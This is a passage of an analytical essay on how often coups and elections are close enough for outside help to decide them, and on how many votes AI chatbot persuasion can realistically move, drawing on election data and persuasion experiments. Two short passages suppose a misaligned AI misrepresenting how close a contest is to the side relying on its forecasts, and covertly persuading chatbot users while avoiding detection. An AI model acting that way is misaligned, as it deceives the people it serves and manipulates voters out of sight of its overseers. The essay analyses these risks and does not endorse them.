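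Sometimes the weaker side fights because giving in would be as bad as losing. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Qi, 2024) uses a standard formula in which plotters act if *p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, where *p* is their chance of success, *B* the benefit of success and *C* the loss from failure. An officer who expects to be shot anyway has almost nothing more to lose by failing, so *C* is close to zero and even a very small chance of success justifies an attempt. Countries that face annexation can be in a similar position.

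### Parity against preponderance

Scholars of international relations have long disputed whether war is more likely between equals or unequals. The balance-of-power school holds that equality restrains both sides. The preponderance school holds that a much stronger state gets what it wants without fighting, because its rival would be foolish to resist. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, observed that a weaker state is more willing to accept any given demand, but its rival also demands more of it, so the two effects on the likelihood of war work against each other.

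In Powell's model, the risk of war depends on the gap between a state's power and what it already has. Suppose two states each hold half of a territory, and war would do each of them damage worth a tenth of it. After subtracting the damage, a state with a 55% chance of winning can expect 45% of the territory from war, less than it already holds, so it has no reason to attack. A state with an 80% chance can expect 70%, so it will demand more land, and its rival may misjudge how much to concede. If the stronger state already held 80% of the land, the two could live in peace despite their unequal strength. *A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020) also identifies a mismatch between military and political power as a key driver of war.

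Statistical findings conflict on whether war is less likely when power is evenly distributed. Powell cites one study that found equality more peaceful, two that found a preponderance of power more peaceful, and others that found no significant relationship. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found equality more peaceful in the nineteenth century and less peaceful in the twentieth. Edward Mansfield found the risk of war lowest when power was either evenly distributed or highly concentrated.

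Later studies of pairs of states partly supported the preponderance school. *Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer 1992) examined all pairs from 1816 to 1965 and found war more likely when neither state was overwhelmingly stronger. But the lack of a much stronger state ranked only fifth of six risk factors, well behind sharing a border and lacking an alliance. *Gravitating toward War* (Hegre 2008) also found less conflict between unequal states. But powerful states fight more in general, so the risk of conflict rises when one state alone grows stronger.

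Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, argued that the link between parity and conflict comes mostly from how states form. States in the same region tend to emerge at about the same time and develop in similar ways, so neighbours have similar strength. Once he accounted for those conditions, the link between parity and military disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared, and he found no link between parity and war. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports that scholars still have no consensus.

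Even if parity makes war more likely, most wars could still be between unequal sides. Suppose 10 of 100 pairs of states are evenly matched and have a 3% risk of war each year, while the other 90 have a 1% risk. The even pairs are three times as prone to war, but they account for only a quarter of the wars. Gibler credits a colleague with pointing out that most real wars are between unequal states or coalitions.

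### Why a 50% success rate does not prove closeness

About half of all coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded, but that does not show that the two sides were usually evenly matched. Suppose ten challengers each try to remove an incumbent, and five succeed. Every challenger could have had a 50% chance, or five of the incumbents could have already lost all their support and been certain to fall, while the other five were completely secure.

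The table compares these possibilities with an intermediate one. The last column shows the effect of help that multiplies each challenger's odds by 1.5, which raises a 50% chance to 60%.

| Chances of the ten challengers | Expected wins | Extra wins with help |
|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 5 | 1.0 |
| Five at 80%, five at 20% | 5 | 0.65 |
| Five at 100%, five at 0% | 5 | 0 |

Forecasts can help tell these cases apart. If informed forecasters picked nearly all the winners, the contests were not coin tosses. A common score for forecasts is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. Over many contests, a forecaster who knew the true chances would score 0.25 in the first row, 0.16 in the second and 0 in the third. But a real forecaster who scores 0.25 may have known too little. Betting odds have the same weakness, and they rarely exist for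 coups because plotters keep their plans secret.

In Qi's data, all 13 attempts in Venezuela failed. Thirteen independent attempts with even chances of success would all fail only about once in 8,000 times, so at least some plotters probably had much worse than even chances.

Unlike forecasts, records of near misses show how small a change would have reversed the result. In Priest and Klein's model, someone who knew all the facts could predict every verdict, but many of the cases that reach trial are close in the sense that a slightly more careful defendant would have won. A historian might look for a regiment that almost changed sides or a message that arrived an hour late. The search has to be equally thorough for successes and failures, since hindsight makes it easy to find a turning point in almost any story.

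### Real and perceived closeness

Rivals bargain over help based on how close they believe the contest is, and they are often wrong. Eitan Hersh, a political scientist who surveyed campaign workers, told Nautilus that they overestimated how close their races were. This was true of incumbents likely to win easily and of challengers with almost no chance.

Suppose a campaign has a 95% chance of winning but believes it has 55%. Help that multiplies its odds by 1.5 would add only 1.6 percentage points to its real chance, but the campaign expects almost 10, so it might pay about six times what the help is worth. Overconfidence has the opposite effect in an even contest. A general who has a 50% chance but believes it is 90% expects the same help to add 3 points when it would add 10, and may turn down an AI that could have decided the war.

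A helper can therefore demand more for its help by making a contest look closer than it is. A misaligned AI could do this if the side it was helping also relied on it for forecasts. It could describe a comfortable lead as a narrow one, or a hopeless position as one that a little more help would rescue. A side is harder to deceive in this way if it gets its forecasts from someone with no help to offer.

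## How often elections are decided by few votes

Few elections are decided by a handful of votes. In *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, Mulligan and Hunter (2001) collected results from 16,577 contested elections to the US House of Representatives between 1898 and 1992, and 40,036 contested state legislative elections between 1968 and 1989. In the official returns, one House race had a margin of one vote and none ended in a tie. Seven state races had a margin of one vote and two ended in ties.

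Most races were not close. The median margin was 22% of the votes cast in House races (about 18,000 votes) and 25% in state races (about 3,300 votes). These figures leave out uncontested elections, which made up more than a fifth of state elections.

### How many results a small shift would reverse

Among the closer races, margins of different sizes were about equally common. A House race was roughly as likely to be decided by one to two points as by three to four, and state races showed a similar pattern up to about ten points. The number of races that help could reverse therefore grows in proportion to the points it adds, so help worth two points could reverse about twice as many races as help worth one.

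Probably between 2% and 3% of House races finished within one point, and about 5% within two. Mulligan and Hunter don't give these shares, but they do report that half of the races finished within 22 points, an average of 2.3% of races for each point, and that small margins were more common than large ones. For state races the shares were closer to 2% and 4%. If both parties contested all 435 House seats, about ten would finish within one point. A helper who had to choose sides in advance would be decisive in only about half of those.

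Election results don't cluster near zero, as they should if competition for the median voter made elections close. The smallest margins were even rarer than the general pattern implies, with 29 state races decided by one to four votes and 46 by 21 to 24.

A given number of votes is also less likely to decide the result in a larger electorate. The state results imply, as a rule of thumb, that if *v* people vote, the chance of a margin under *m* votes is about 2*m*/*v*, as long as *m* is much smaller than *v*. A race with 20,000 voters has about a 1% chance of a margin under 100 votes. With 300,000 voters, roughly the turnout in a House district today, the chance is about 0.07%.

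Elections are close when a candidate's overall support falls near 50%, as it sometimes does, rather than because thousands of undecided people split evenly by chance. Mulligan and Hunter show this with a race in which 100,000 people vote independently, each with a 61% chance of backing the favourite. Individual variations almost cancel out, so the chance of a tie or a one-vote margin is only about 1 in 10^1108. Such results occurred far more often in actual House races, about 1 in 20,000, because candidates differ in popularity and events move many voters together.

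### What happens after a very close count

Mulligan and Hunter checked old newspaper reports on the ten elections with official margins of zero or one vote, and only five of those results held up. The count in the House race, in New York in 1910, contained an arithmetic error, and the winner was probably six votes ahead. In a North Dakota race in 1978, a second recount turned a one-vote win into a six-vote loss. Rhode Island reran a tied state senate race two months later, and one candidate won by 508 votes.

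The closest US Senate race in history was in New Hampshire in 1974. According to Higham's *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory* (2026), the first count put Louis Wyman ahead by 355 votes, a recount put John Durkin ahead by 10, and another put Wyman ahead by 2. After weeks of argument in the Senate, the state voted again and Durkin won by 27,000 votes. Two votes would have changed the result of the last recount, but a small amount of help could not have changed the result of the new election.

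A very close election thus becomes a dispute over which ballots count, and lawyers and officials, not only voters, can decide it. An AI good at finding errors in records might help, though usually not much. *How Do Election Recounts Work* (Greene, 2026) reports that 26 states and Washington, D.C. recount automatically when a margin is small enough. After the November 2026 elections, a hand recount of more than 325,000 ballots in a Minnesota House district changed the margin by only seven votes. Larger mistakes do occur, and *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026) mentions an Ohio legislative race that changed hands after officials found uncounted ballots.

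### The Electoral College

In US presidential elections, each state has a number of electors, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 to win. Nearly all states give all their electors to the statewide winner, so one state can decide the presidency. *The Risk of Narrow, Disputable Results in the U.S. Electoral College* (Geruso and Spears, 2020) estimates how often a small number of votes decides the outcome.

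There have been too few real presidential elections to measure how often a few votes decide them, so Geruso and Spears used simulated ones. Two sets came from forecasts of the 2020 election by *The Economist* and the website FiveThirtyEight, each with 40,000 results. They took two percentage points off the Democrats' vote share in every state, because polls that year had overstated it. A third set, with 100,000 results for each period, came from a model of past voting going back to 1836. For each simulated election, they found the fewest votes they could remove from the winner to reverse the outcome.

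That number is the margin. A helper who persuades the winner's supporters to switch needs only about half that many people, since each switch reduces the margin by two votes. The table gives the chance that the presidency is decided by a margin no larger than the one shown, at 2020 turnout. The ranges cover the estimates from the three models.

| Margin in votes | Voters who must switch | In a single state | Split across up to three states |
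|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | about 75 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 7,500 | about 3,750 | 3% | 3% |
| 15,000 | about 7,500 | 5–6% | 6–7% |
| 75,000 | about 37,500 | 13–17% | 24–25% |
| 150,000 | about 75,000 | 18–23% | 35–39% |

Only the historical model is detailed enough to give the figure for 150 votes. The others agree closely for larger margins, despite their different assumptions. Someone who votes in 15 presidential elections has a better than even chance of seeing at least one decided by a margin in a single state equal to 0.01% of the national vote.

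Very close US presidential elections were nearly as likely in the mid-nineteenth century and after Reconstruction as they are today. A margin of 889 votes in South Carolina decided the 1876 election, and a margin of 3,773 in California decided the 1916 election. Between 1916 and 1956, when landslides were common, the chance of a margin within 0.01% of turnout was about 1.5%, compared with more than 5% now.

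In one respect, these figures overstate how easily an AI could decide an election, because Geruso and Spears identify the decisive state after seeing the result, whereas a campaign has to guess beforehand. An AI that could win 7,500 votes in one state would need to pick the decisive state and help the side that would otherwise lose.

### Why two stages can make an election closer

The Electoral College's 51 separate chances for a close result don't necessarily make close results more common, although many legal scholars assume they must. Geruso and Spears show this with a small example. Three states each have 1,000 voters and one elector, and the Republican's expected vote shares are 35%, 53% and 65%. Each state's actual share varies around its expected share with a standard deviation of five points. The middle state nearly always decides the election, and on average 47 of its voters would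 have to switch to reverse the result. In a single national vote, where the Republican's expected share is 51%, an average of 73 voters would have to switch.

If the expected shares are 20%, 63% and 70%, the national figure is still 51%, and reversing a national vote still takes 73 switches on average. But the middle state is now safely Republican, so reversing the two-stage result takes 130. A two-stage system is closer only when the states likely to decide it are closely divided, as several American states are. When Geruso and Spears moved every state in their simulations 15 points further towards the party it already favoured, the chance of a very close result fell by a factor of about 100.

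They then compared the Electoral College with races for senator and governor in the 50 states and presidential elections in 15 OECD countries, all decided directly by popular vote. They measured how much the vote share varied between elections and assumed that every race was evenly matched beforehand, which overstates how often such races are close. Even so, the chance of a margin within 0.1% of the vote averaged about 0.4% for the senate and governor races and 0.6% for the OECD presidential elections. The comparable figure for the Electoral College is at least 18%.

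A national vote for the US presidency might be closer than those races, because the two parties are so evenly matched. From 1988 to 2016, the standard deviation of the Republican share of the national vote was a little under three points. If the race were level beforehand, that would imply a chance of about 1.3%, still far below 18%. Geruso and Spears calculate that the standard deviation would have to be 0.076 points to match the Electoral College, and that a candidate would then almost never win as much as 50.5%.

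This contrast matters mainly for help that a campaign can concentrate in one place. A margin of 150,000 votes is 0.1% of the national total but three points in a state with five million voters. An AI that persuaded voters equally well everywhere would have to shift the margin by three points nationwide to reverse the state's result. If it could work only in that state, it would have to shift the margin by just 150,000 votes in total.

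### Florida in 2000

The 2000 US presidential election was decided by 537 votes in Florida. Al Gore led the national vote by more than 500,000, but the presidency depended on Florida, where George W. Bush was 1,784 votes ahead after the first count. State law required a machine recount, which cut his lead to about 300. Overseas absentee ballots then raised it to 930, and hand recounts in a few counties reduced it to the 537 that the state certified. In December the US Supreme Court ended a wider hand recount. Florida's 25 electors gave Bush 271, one more than he needed.

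Palm Beach County had used a "butterfly ballot", which listed the candidates on two facing pages with a single column of punch holes between them. Gore's name was second on the left-hand page, but his hole was third. The second hole was for Pat Buchanan, a conservative candidate at the top of the right-hand page. *The Butterfly Did It* (Wand et al., 2001) estimated that more than 2,000 Democrats voted for Buchanan by mistake, about four times Bush's final margin.

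They compared Buchanan's election-day votes in the county with his absentee votes, which were cast on a different ballot. His share of the absentee vote was only a quarter of his share on election day, and no other Florida county showed a significant gap of that kind. His election-day votes also came disproportionately from Democratic precincts and from people who voted for the Democrat for the Senate.

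So the ballot design probably cost Gore the presidency. But so did several other things:

- Ralph Nader, the Green Party candidate, received about 97,000 votes in Florida. Gore would have won if Nader's absence had given him a net gain of 538, which is about 0.6% of that number.
- The overseas ballots added roughly 600 votes to Bush's lead, more than his final margin.
- News organisations later reviewed about 175,000 rejected ballots. Bush would have stayed ahead under the partial recounts that Gore's lawyers had requested, but Gore would have led by between 60 and 171 votes under several ways of recounting the whole state.

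Each of these was decisive by the same test, since Gore would have won without it. It makes no sense to ask which one "really" decided the election, or to divide the credit into shares that add up to 100%. The official who designed the ballot was herself a Democrat and wanted larger type for elderly voters.

A smaller margin makes it easier for help to be decisive, but it also means that more people can claim their help was decisive. If Bush had won by 100,000 votes, far fewer factors could have reversed the result, and a helper who had supplied that many votes would have stood out.

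In the simulations, a margin as small as Florida's, relative to national turnout, has only about a 1 in 300 chance of occurring, so a campaign can't count on one.

### Close results in other countries

A popular vote for president can be close in percentage terms even when the margin is hundreds of thousands of votes. Felipe Calderón won Mexico's 2006 election by less than 0.6 percentage points, or more than 230,000 votes. Yoon Suk Yeol won South Korea's 2022 election by 0.7 points, or nearly 250,000 votes. Reversing either result would have required more than 100,000 people to switch their votes from the winner to the runner-up.

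Parliamentary elections can be decided by far fewer votes, because votes determine seats and seats then determine who governs. In Australia in 1961, the governing coalition kept its narrow majority with the help of a seat it won by 130 votes. Proportional systems match seats to votes more closely, but many require a party to win a minimum share of the vote to enter parliament. In Germany's 2025 election, the party BSW officially finished about 9,500 votes short of the required 5%, out of nearly 50 million votes. If it had entered parliament, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats would have lacked a joint majority and needed a third partner to form their government. Help for a small party that was not expected to govern could therefore have changed the governing coalition.

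Striking cases like these are easy to remember, but they don't show how often control of a parliament is this close. Measuring that would take a count like Mulligan and Hunter's for whole chambers.

### Close seats and close control in 2026

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, Democrat Jake Johnson won Minnesota's 1st district by 317 votes (Commander, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*, 2026), and Democrat Chuck Hubbard won North Carolina's 5th district by 330 votes out of 287,000 (Inquisitr, *Virginia Foxx concedes North Carolina House race to Chuck Hubbard*, 2026). A shift of 0.12 points to the Republicans would have reversed both results. In the New Hampshire House of Representatives, whose 400 members represent very small districts, four members won by a single vote (Political Wire, *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote*, 2026).

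Control of Congress was not close. Commander gives the Democrats 260 House seats and the Republicans 173, with two runoffs pending in Louisiana. A majority requires 218 seats, so the Republicans would still be 43 short if they won both runoffs. Reversing the results in Minnesota and North Carolina would have left the Democrats with 258. An early, unofficial tally in The Green Papers' *120th U.S. House Popular Vote* (2026) put the national House vote at about 56% to 42%.

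The Senate was similar. The closest race was in Mississippi, where Higham reports a Democratic lead of 5,611 votes, about 0.6 points, a week after the election. But *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the Democrats won 56 seats. That left the Republicans six short of the 50 they needed to keep control, because the vice president breaks ties. Sondagio's *Alaska Senate race 2026 result* (2026) ranks Alaska, which the Democrats won by 4.3 points, as the fifth-closest Senate race. The Republicans won at least one of the four closer races, taking Louisiana by 1.8 points, according to The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary* (2026). So even if the Republicans had won every race they lost by 4.3 points or less, they would have gained at most four seats.

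Three days before the election, Call the Map's *2026 House forecast* (2026) gave the Democrats an 83% chance of winning the House and an 80% chance of taking between 212 and 261 seats. Under the noise model, that range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 19 seats. If an AI could have guaranteed the Republicans two seats that they would otherwise have lost, their chance of controlling the House would have risen from 17% to just under 20%. An AI certain to decide who held two seats would therefore have had less than a 3% chance of deciding who controlled the House.

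The previous House was much more evenly divided. Republicans had won 220 seats to the Democrats' 215, so the Democrats needed only three more for a majority, as Stevenson notes in *10 House Races That Will Decide the Midterms* (2026). The three narrowest Republican wins in 2024 had a combined margin of about 7,300 votes, and fewer than 4,000 voters switching sides in those districts would have changed control. In 2017, two candidates for Virginia's House of Delegates tied with 11,608 votes each. An official drew the Republican's name from a bowl, which gave his party a majority of 51 to 49.

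On election day in 2026, *Senate election results* (Skinner, Gooding and Frank, 2026) still described control of the Senate as uncertain. A party that believed this might have paid an AI a great deal for help in a few close states, although the Democrats won the chamber with five seats to spare.

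## How many votes AI help can move

An AI can win votes only from people who pay attention to it, and most voters ignore political messages. Some of those who respond change their minds, but part of that change fades before election day, and some of the people affected never vote. The effect on the margin is therefore a chain of fractions multiplied together:

votes = 2 × *N* × *e* × *c* × *k* × *t*

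*N* is the number of voters contacted, and *e* is the share who engage with the AI. Of those who engage, *c* is the share who switch to the AI's candidate. *k* is the share of switches that last until election day, and *t* is the share of the remaining switchers who vote. The formula includes a 2 because each switch moves the margin by two votes. If a campaign contacts 1 million voters, 2% engage, 5% of those switch, half the switches last and 70% of the remaining switchers vote, the margin moves by 700 votes.

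Most experiments measure only *c*, because researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, warns that this persuasive ability may be harder to turn into real-world influence.

### Getting voters to reply

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (October 2026) describes a growing number of midterm campaigns that used chatbots to text voters, including that of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who called himself "personally pretty against AI". According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter answers.

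Few voters reply to political chatbots. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, so the chatbot almost certainly did not decide the race. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites another campaign, which told CBS News that 1.7% of the voters it targeted had responded.

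Vector Political, which sells AI texting, reported a higher response rate to NPR, 5–10%. But it said only 10–20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts, which is 0.5–2% of everyone contacted. The company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts.

Online advertisements did about as well in an earlier test. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) advertised through Meta, Facebook's parent company, offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

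The same researchers estimated that a chatbot cost $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertising. Running the AI cost about five cents per conversation, and nearly all the other spending went on finding people to talk to. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it was based on older models, which were no more persuasive than the advertisements.

The comparison also favoured chatbots, because Chen and colleagues assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect in real life while advertisements would keep only 1% of the effect measured in a survey. That 1% was the lowest of twelve experts' guesses, and the median was 14%. At 14%, the advertisements would have cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbots. Voters counted as persuaded if they changed their view of a policy, which is easier than changing their vote.

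### What a conversation changes

Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025) had chatbots argue for a leading candidate in conversations with voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points. Americans may have been harder to move because they already had firm opinions of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

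A four-point move on such a scale could come from many people warming slightly to a candidate they still opposed, so it does not mean that 4% of people switched sides. The American study also asked about votes, and Futurism reports that the chatbot supporting Harris changed the vote of one participant in 21, while the one supporting Trump changed one in 35. Participants stated these voting intentions after a conversation, and nobody observed their ballots.

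In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows the change in agreement compared with a non-political conversation.

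| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13–14 |

For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their scores rose by only about a point, which could have been due to chance.

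The AI lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters when the researchers limited its replies to roughly human speed and length. Debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

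Campaign texts are similarly limited in length. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, tells campaigns to have their bots introduce themselves in a sentence and then ask a question. An AI that sends short texts may be closer to the length-limited AI in the experiment, which was no better than a well-prepared debater.

For a campaign, though, the usual alternative to a chatbot is an advertisement. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) randomly assigned Americans to watch an unrelated video, watch a campaign-style video of 30–60 seconds, or talk with one of four chatbots. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition rose by 20.3 percentage points with the chatbots and 13.5 with the campaign-style video. The chatbots raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with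 5.9 for an advertisement. The 5.9 figure came from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants, because a technical fault left the new video blank.

Unlike the figures for the debaters, these are changes in the share of people who supported a position. But the experiment made participants watch the video and paid them to chat, so it didn't test whether a campaign could more easily get voters to watch or to chat. A short video can play before something people want to watch, whereas a conversation needs their cooperation. David Rand, who co-wrote the *Nature* study, calls getting people to engage "a high bar to clear" in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

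### Persuasion without a campaign message

An AI that people already use for other things would not need to text them. To test persuasion by such an AI, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

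Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly a thousand people, too few to measure a one-point effect precisely.

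A weak effect can matter if it reaches enough people. A chatbot that shifts opinion by one percentage point among 2 million regular users changes 20,000 people's opinions. If a campaign texts 2 million voters and 1.7% engage, a 21-point effect changes only 7,140 people's opinions. A misaligned AI inside a popular chatbot might therefore change more opinions than one that worked openly for a campaign, although it would have to avoid detection across millions of conversations.

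Voters have also begun to ask chatbots for advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two places in the mayoral primary. She asked the chatbot Claude how to vote, and it recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass. People who ask such questions are already willing to engage, which is usually the obstacle. But an AI that only answers their questions may not move opinion much. In experiments reported in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models were persuasive when researchers told them to argue for a side but had no detectable effect when they gave information in their usual way.

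### How much of the change lasts

Most of the effect of a conversation disappears within weeks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the original change remained after a month. In the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, a 13-point rise in support for in-state tuition fell to 5 points after five weeks, or 38% of the original effect. The effect on an average of three immigration questions lasted better, with 57% remaining.

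In the longest follow-up, from the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their views again five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

A campaign can avoid some of this loss by talking to voters in the last few days before the election, when other campaigns are also sending the most messages. Postal and early voting make the timing harder, because some people have already voted by then.

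### Opinions, actions and votes

To win a vote, a campaign needs someone to prefer its candidate and to cast a ballot, and an AI that is good at changing opinions may not be equally good at getting people to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied both abilities with 14,779 British adults. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition by going to another website and giving their name and email address. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

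In both experiments, there was almost no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed people's opinions and how many signatures it produced. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but the increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported it.

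The experiments with canvassers also measured real donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

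Signing a petition or giving away a small bonus takes a minute at the end of a paid survey, whereas voting can mean registering, travelling and waiting in line weeks later. None of these experiments checked whether anyone's vote changed. Ordinary advertising has a small effect on votes. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites an estimate of 0.7 percentage points, which researchers could not distinguish from zero.

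### A worked illustration

Suppose a presidential campaign uses an AI chatbot to persuade voters in a single state. The campaign contacts 2 million voters, and 1.7%, or 34,000, engage with the chatbot. The covert and open persuasion experiments found effects of 1 and 21 points. If those percentages of the 34,000 switched to the campaign's candidate, 340 to 7,140 people would switch, and the margin would move by 680 to 14,280 votes.

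The upper figure is much too high for votes. It comes from an economic policy, where loyalties are weaker than in a presidential race. Applying it to votes means assuming that every switch lasts, that every switcher votes, and that people who answer a text read as attentively as people in a study. Some of the people who answer will also already support the candidate, so their votes can't be switched.

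The last column of the table replaces some of these assumptions. It uses the *Nature* study's average, in which about one voter in 25 switched, and assumes that 40% of the switches last and that 70% of the voters whose switch lasts turn out to vote.

| | 1-point effect | 21-point effect | Based on voting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters contacted | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Engage (1.7%) | 34,000 | 34,000 | 34,000 |
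| Switch | 340 | 7,140 | 1,360 |
| Still switched on election day | 340 | 7,140 | 544 |
| Vote | 340 | 7,140 | 381 |
| Change in the margin | 680 | 14,280 | 762 |

If all the conversations took place just before the election and no switches faded, the last column would show about 1,900 votes. Either way, the more realistic estimate is near the bottom of the range.

In Geruso and Spears's simulations of presidential elections, a single state decides the result by 15,000 votes or fewer about 5–6% of the time. The chance that it does so by no more than 680 to 762 votes is about 0.3%. Help that moves that many votes would be decisive even less often, because the helper has to pick the side and the state beforehand. It would have been enough to reverse Florida in 2000, but it would hardly ever decide a presidential election.

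If 200,000 voters are contacted in a US House district, the same fractions give about 76 votes, too few to have reversed either of the two House races that Democrats won by a little over 300 votes in November 2026. The 21-point effect would give 1,428 votes, enough to reverse both.

People could do much of this work too. At 14 minutes each, 34,000 conversations take about 7,900 hours, or four weeks of full-time work for 50 people. A presidential campaign could hire that many, but for a House candidate with a small staff, an AI that answers everyone within seconds may be the only affordable way to have the conversations.

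The campaign loses far more votes to low engagement than to weak arguments. If all 5 million voters in a large state had the conversation, the margin would move by 112,000 votes, more than two percentage points, at the fractions in the last column. In the simulations, a single state decides the presidency by 75,000 votes or fewer in 13–17% of elections. An AI that could get most voters to talk to it would therefore be much more dangerous than one that argued slightly better with the few who reply.

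### Whether AI moved votes in 2026

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked outside experiments, it should have been visible in the midterms. He cites a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of the spending. If the advertisements had changed minds, he reasons, a late swing should have made Republicans do better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also cites reporting by Poynter, a journalism institute, that campaigns did not find the advertisements very effective.

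This is good evidence that AI did not move the national vote several points towards the Republicans, but it can't rule out the smaller effects in the illustration. In a state where 5 million people vote, four points is 200,000 votes, while the highest estimate in the illustration, 14,280 votes, is only 0.3 points. An effect that small could decide a close Senate race, but pollsters could not detect it even if their polls were otherwise accurate, let alone when they missed by four points for other reasons.

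The polls also can't show what would have happened without the advertisements. Republicans might have lost by slightly more. And if AI persuaded voters in September, the October polls would already have included the effect.

Most of the $187 million also has little to do with the experiments, which found the largest effects in conversations, a small part of what campaigns did. AI may have made video advertisements cheaper without making them more persuasive. Tadepalli's point about low reply rates is stronger, because they explain how a chatbot can beat champion debaters in a study and still move few votes.

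He also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The report is from 2024, so it shows how hard it was to find an audience then but is weak evidence of how persuasive current models are.

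A campaign could measure the effect of its chatbot much better than polls can. Suppose that 1.7% of the people it texts engage with the chatbot, and that the chatbot changes the votes of 5% of those who do. Averaged over everyone contacted, the effect is 0.085 percentage points. To detect this reliably by comparing voters who got texts with voters who did not, the campaign would have to learn the votes of more than 5 million people in each group. But if it waited for people to reply and then randomly gave half of them a conversation about something else, it would need only about 1,600 people in each group. Campaigns may have run tests like this privately, and the companies that sell AI texting told NPR that their clients were reluctant to go public.

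### Turnout, targeting and other campaign work

The petition experiments suggest that AI may be better at getting existing supporters to act than at persuading opponents. Jessica Alter of the Democratic group Tech for Campaigns told NPR that texting can still help to raise turnout. Each supporter who votes instead of staying at home adds one vote to the margin, half as much as an opponent who switches sides. If 34,000 supporters talked to the AI and its 19.7-point effect on signing petitions carried over fully to voting, it would add about 6,700 votes. The real number would be much lower, because many supporters would vote anyway and voting takes more effort than signing a petition.

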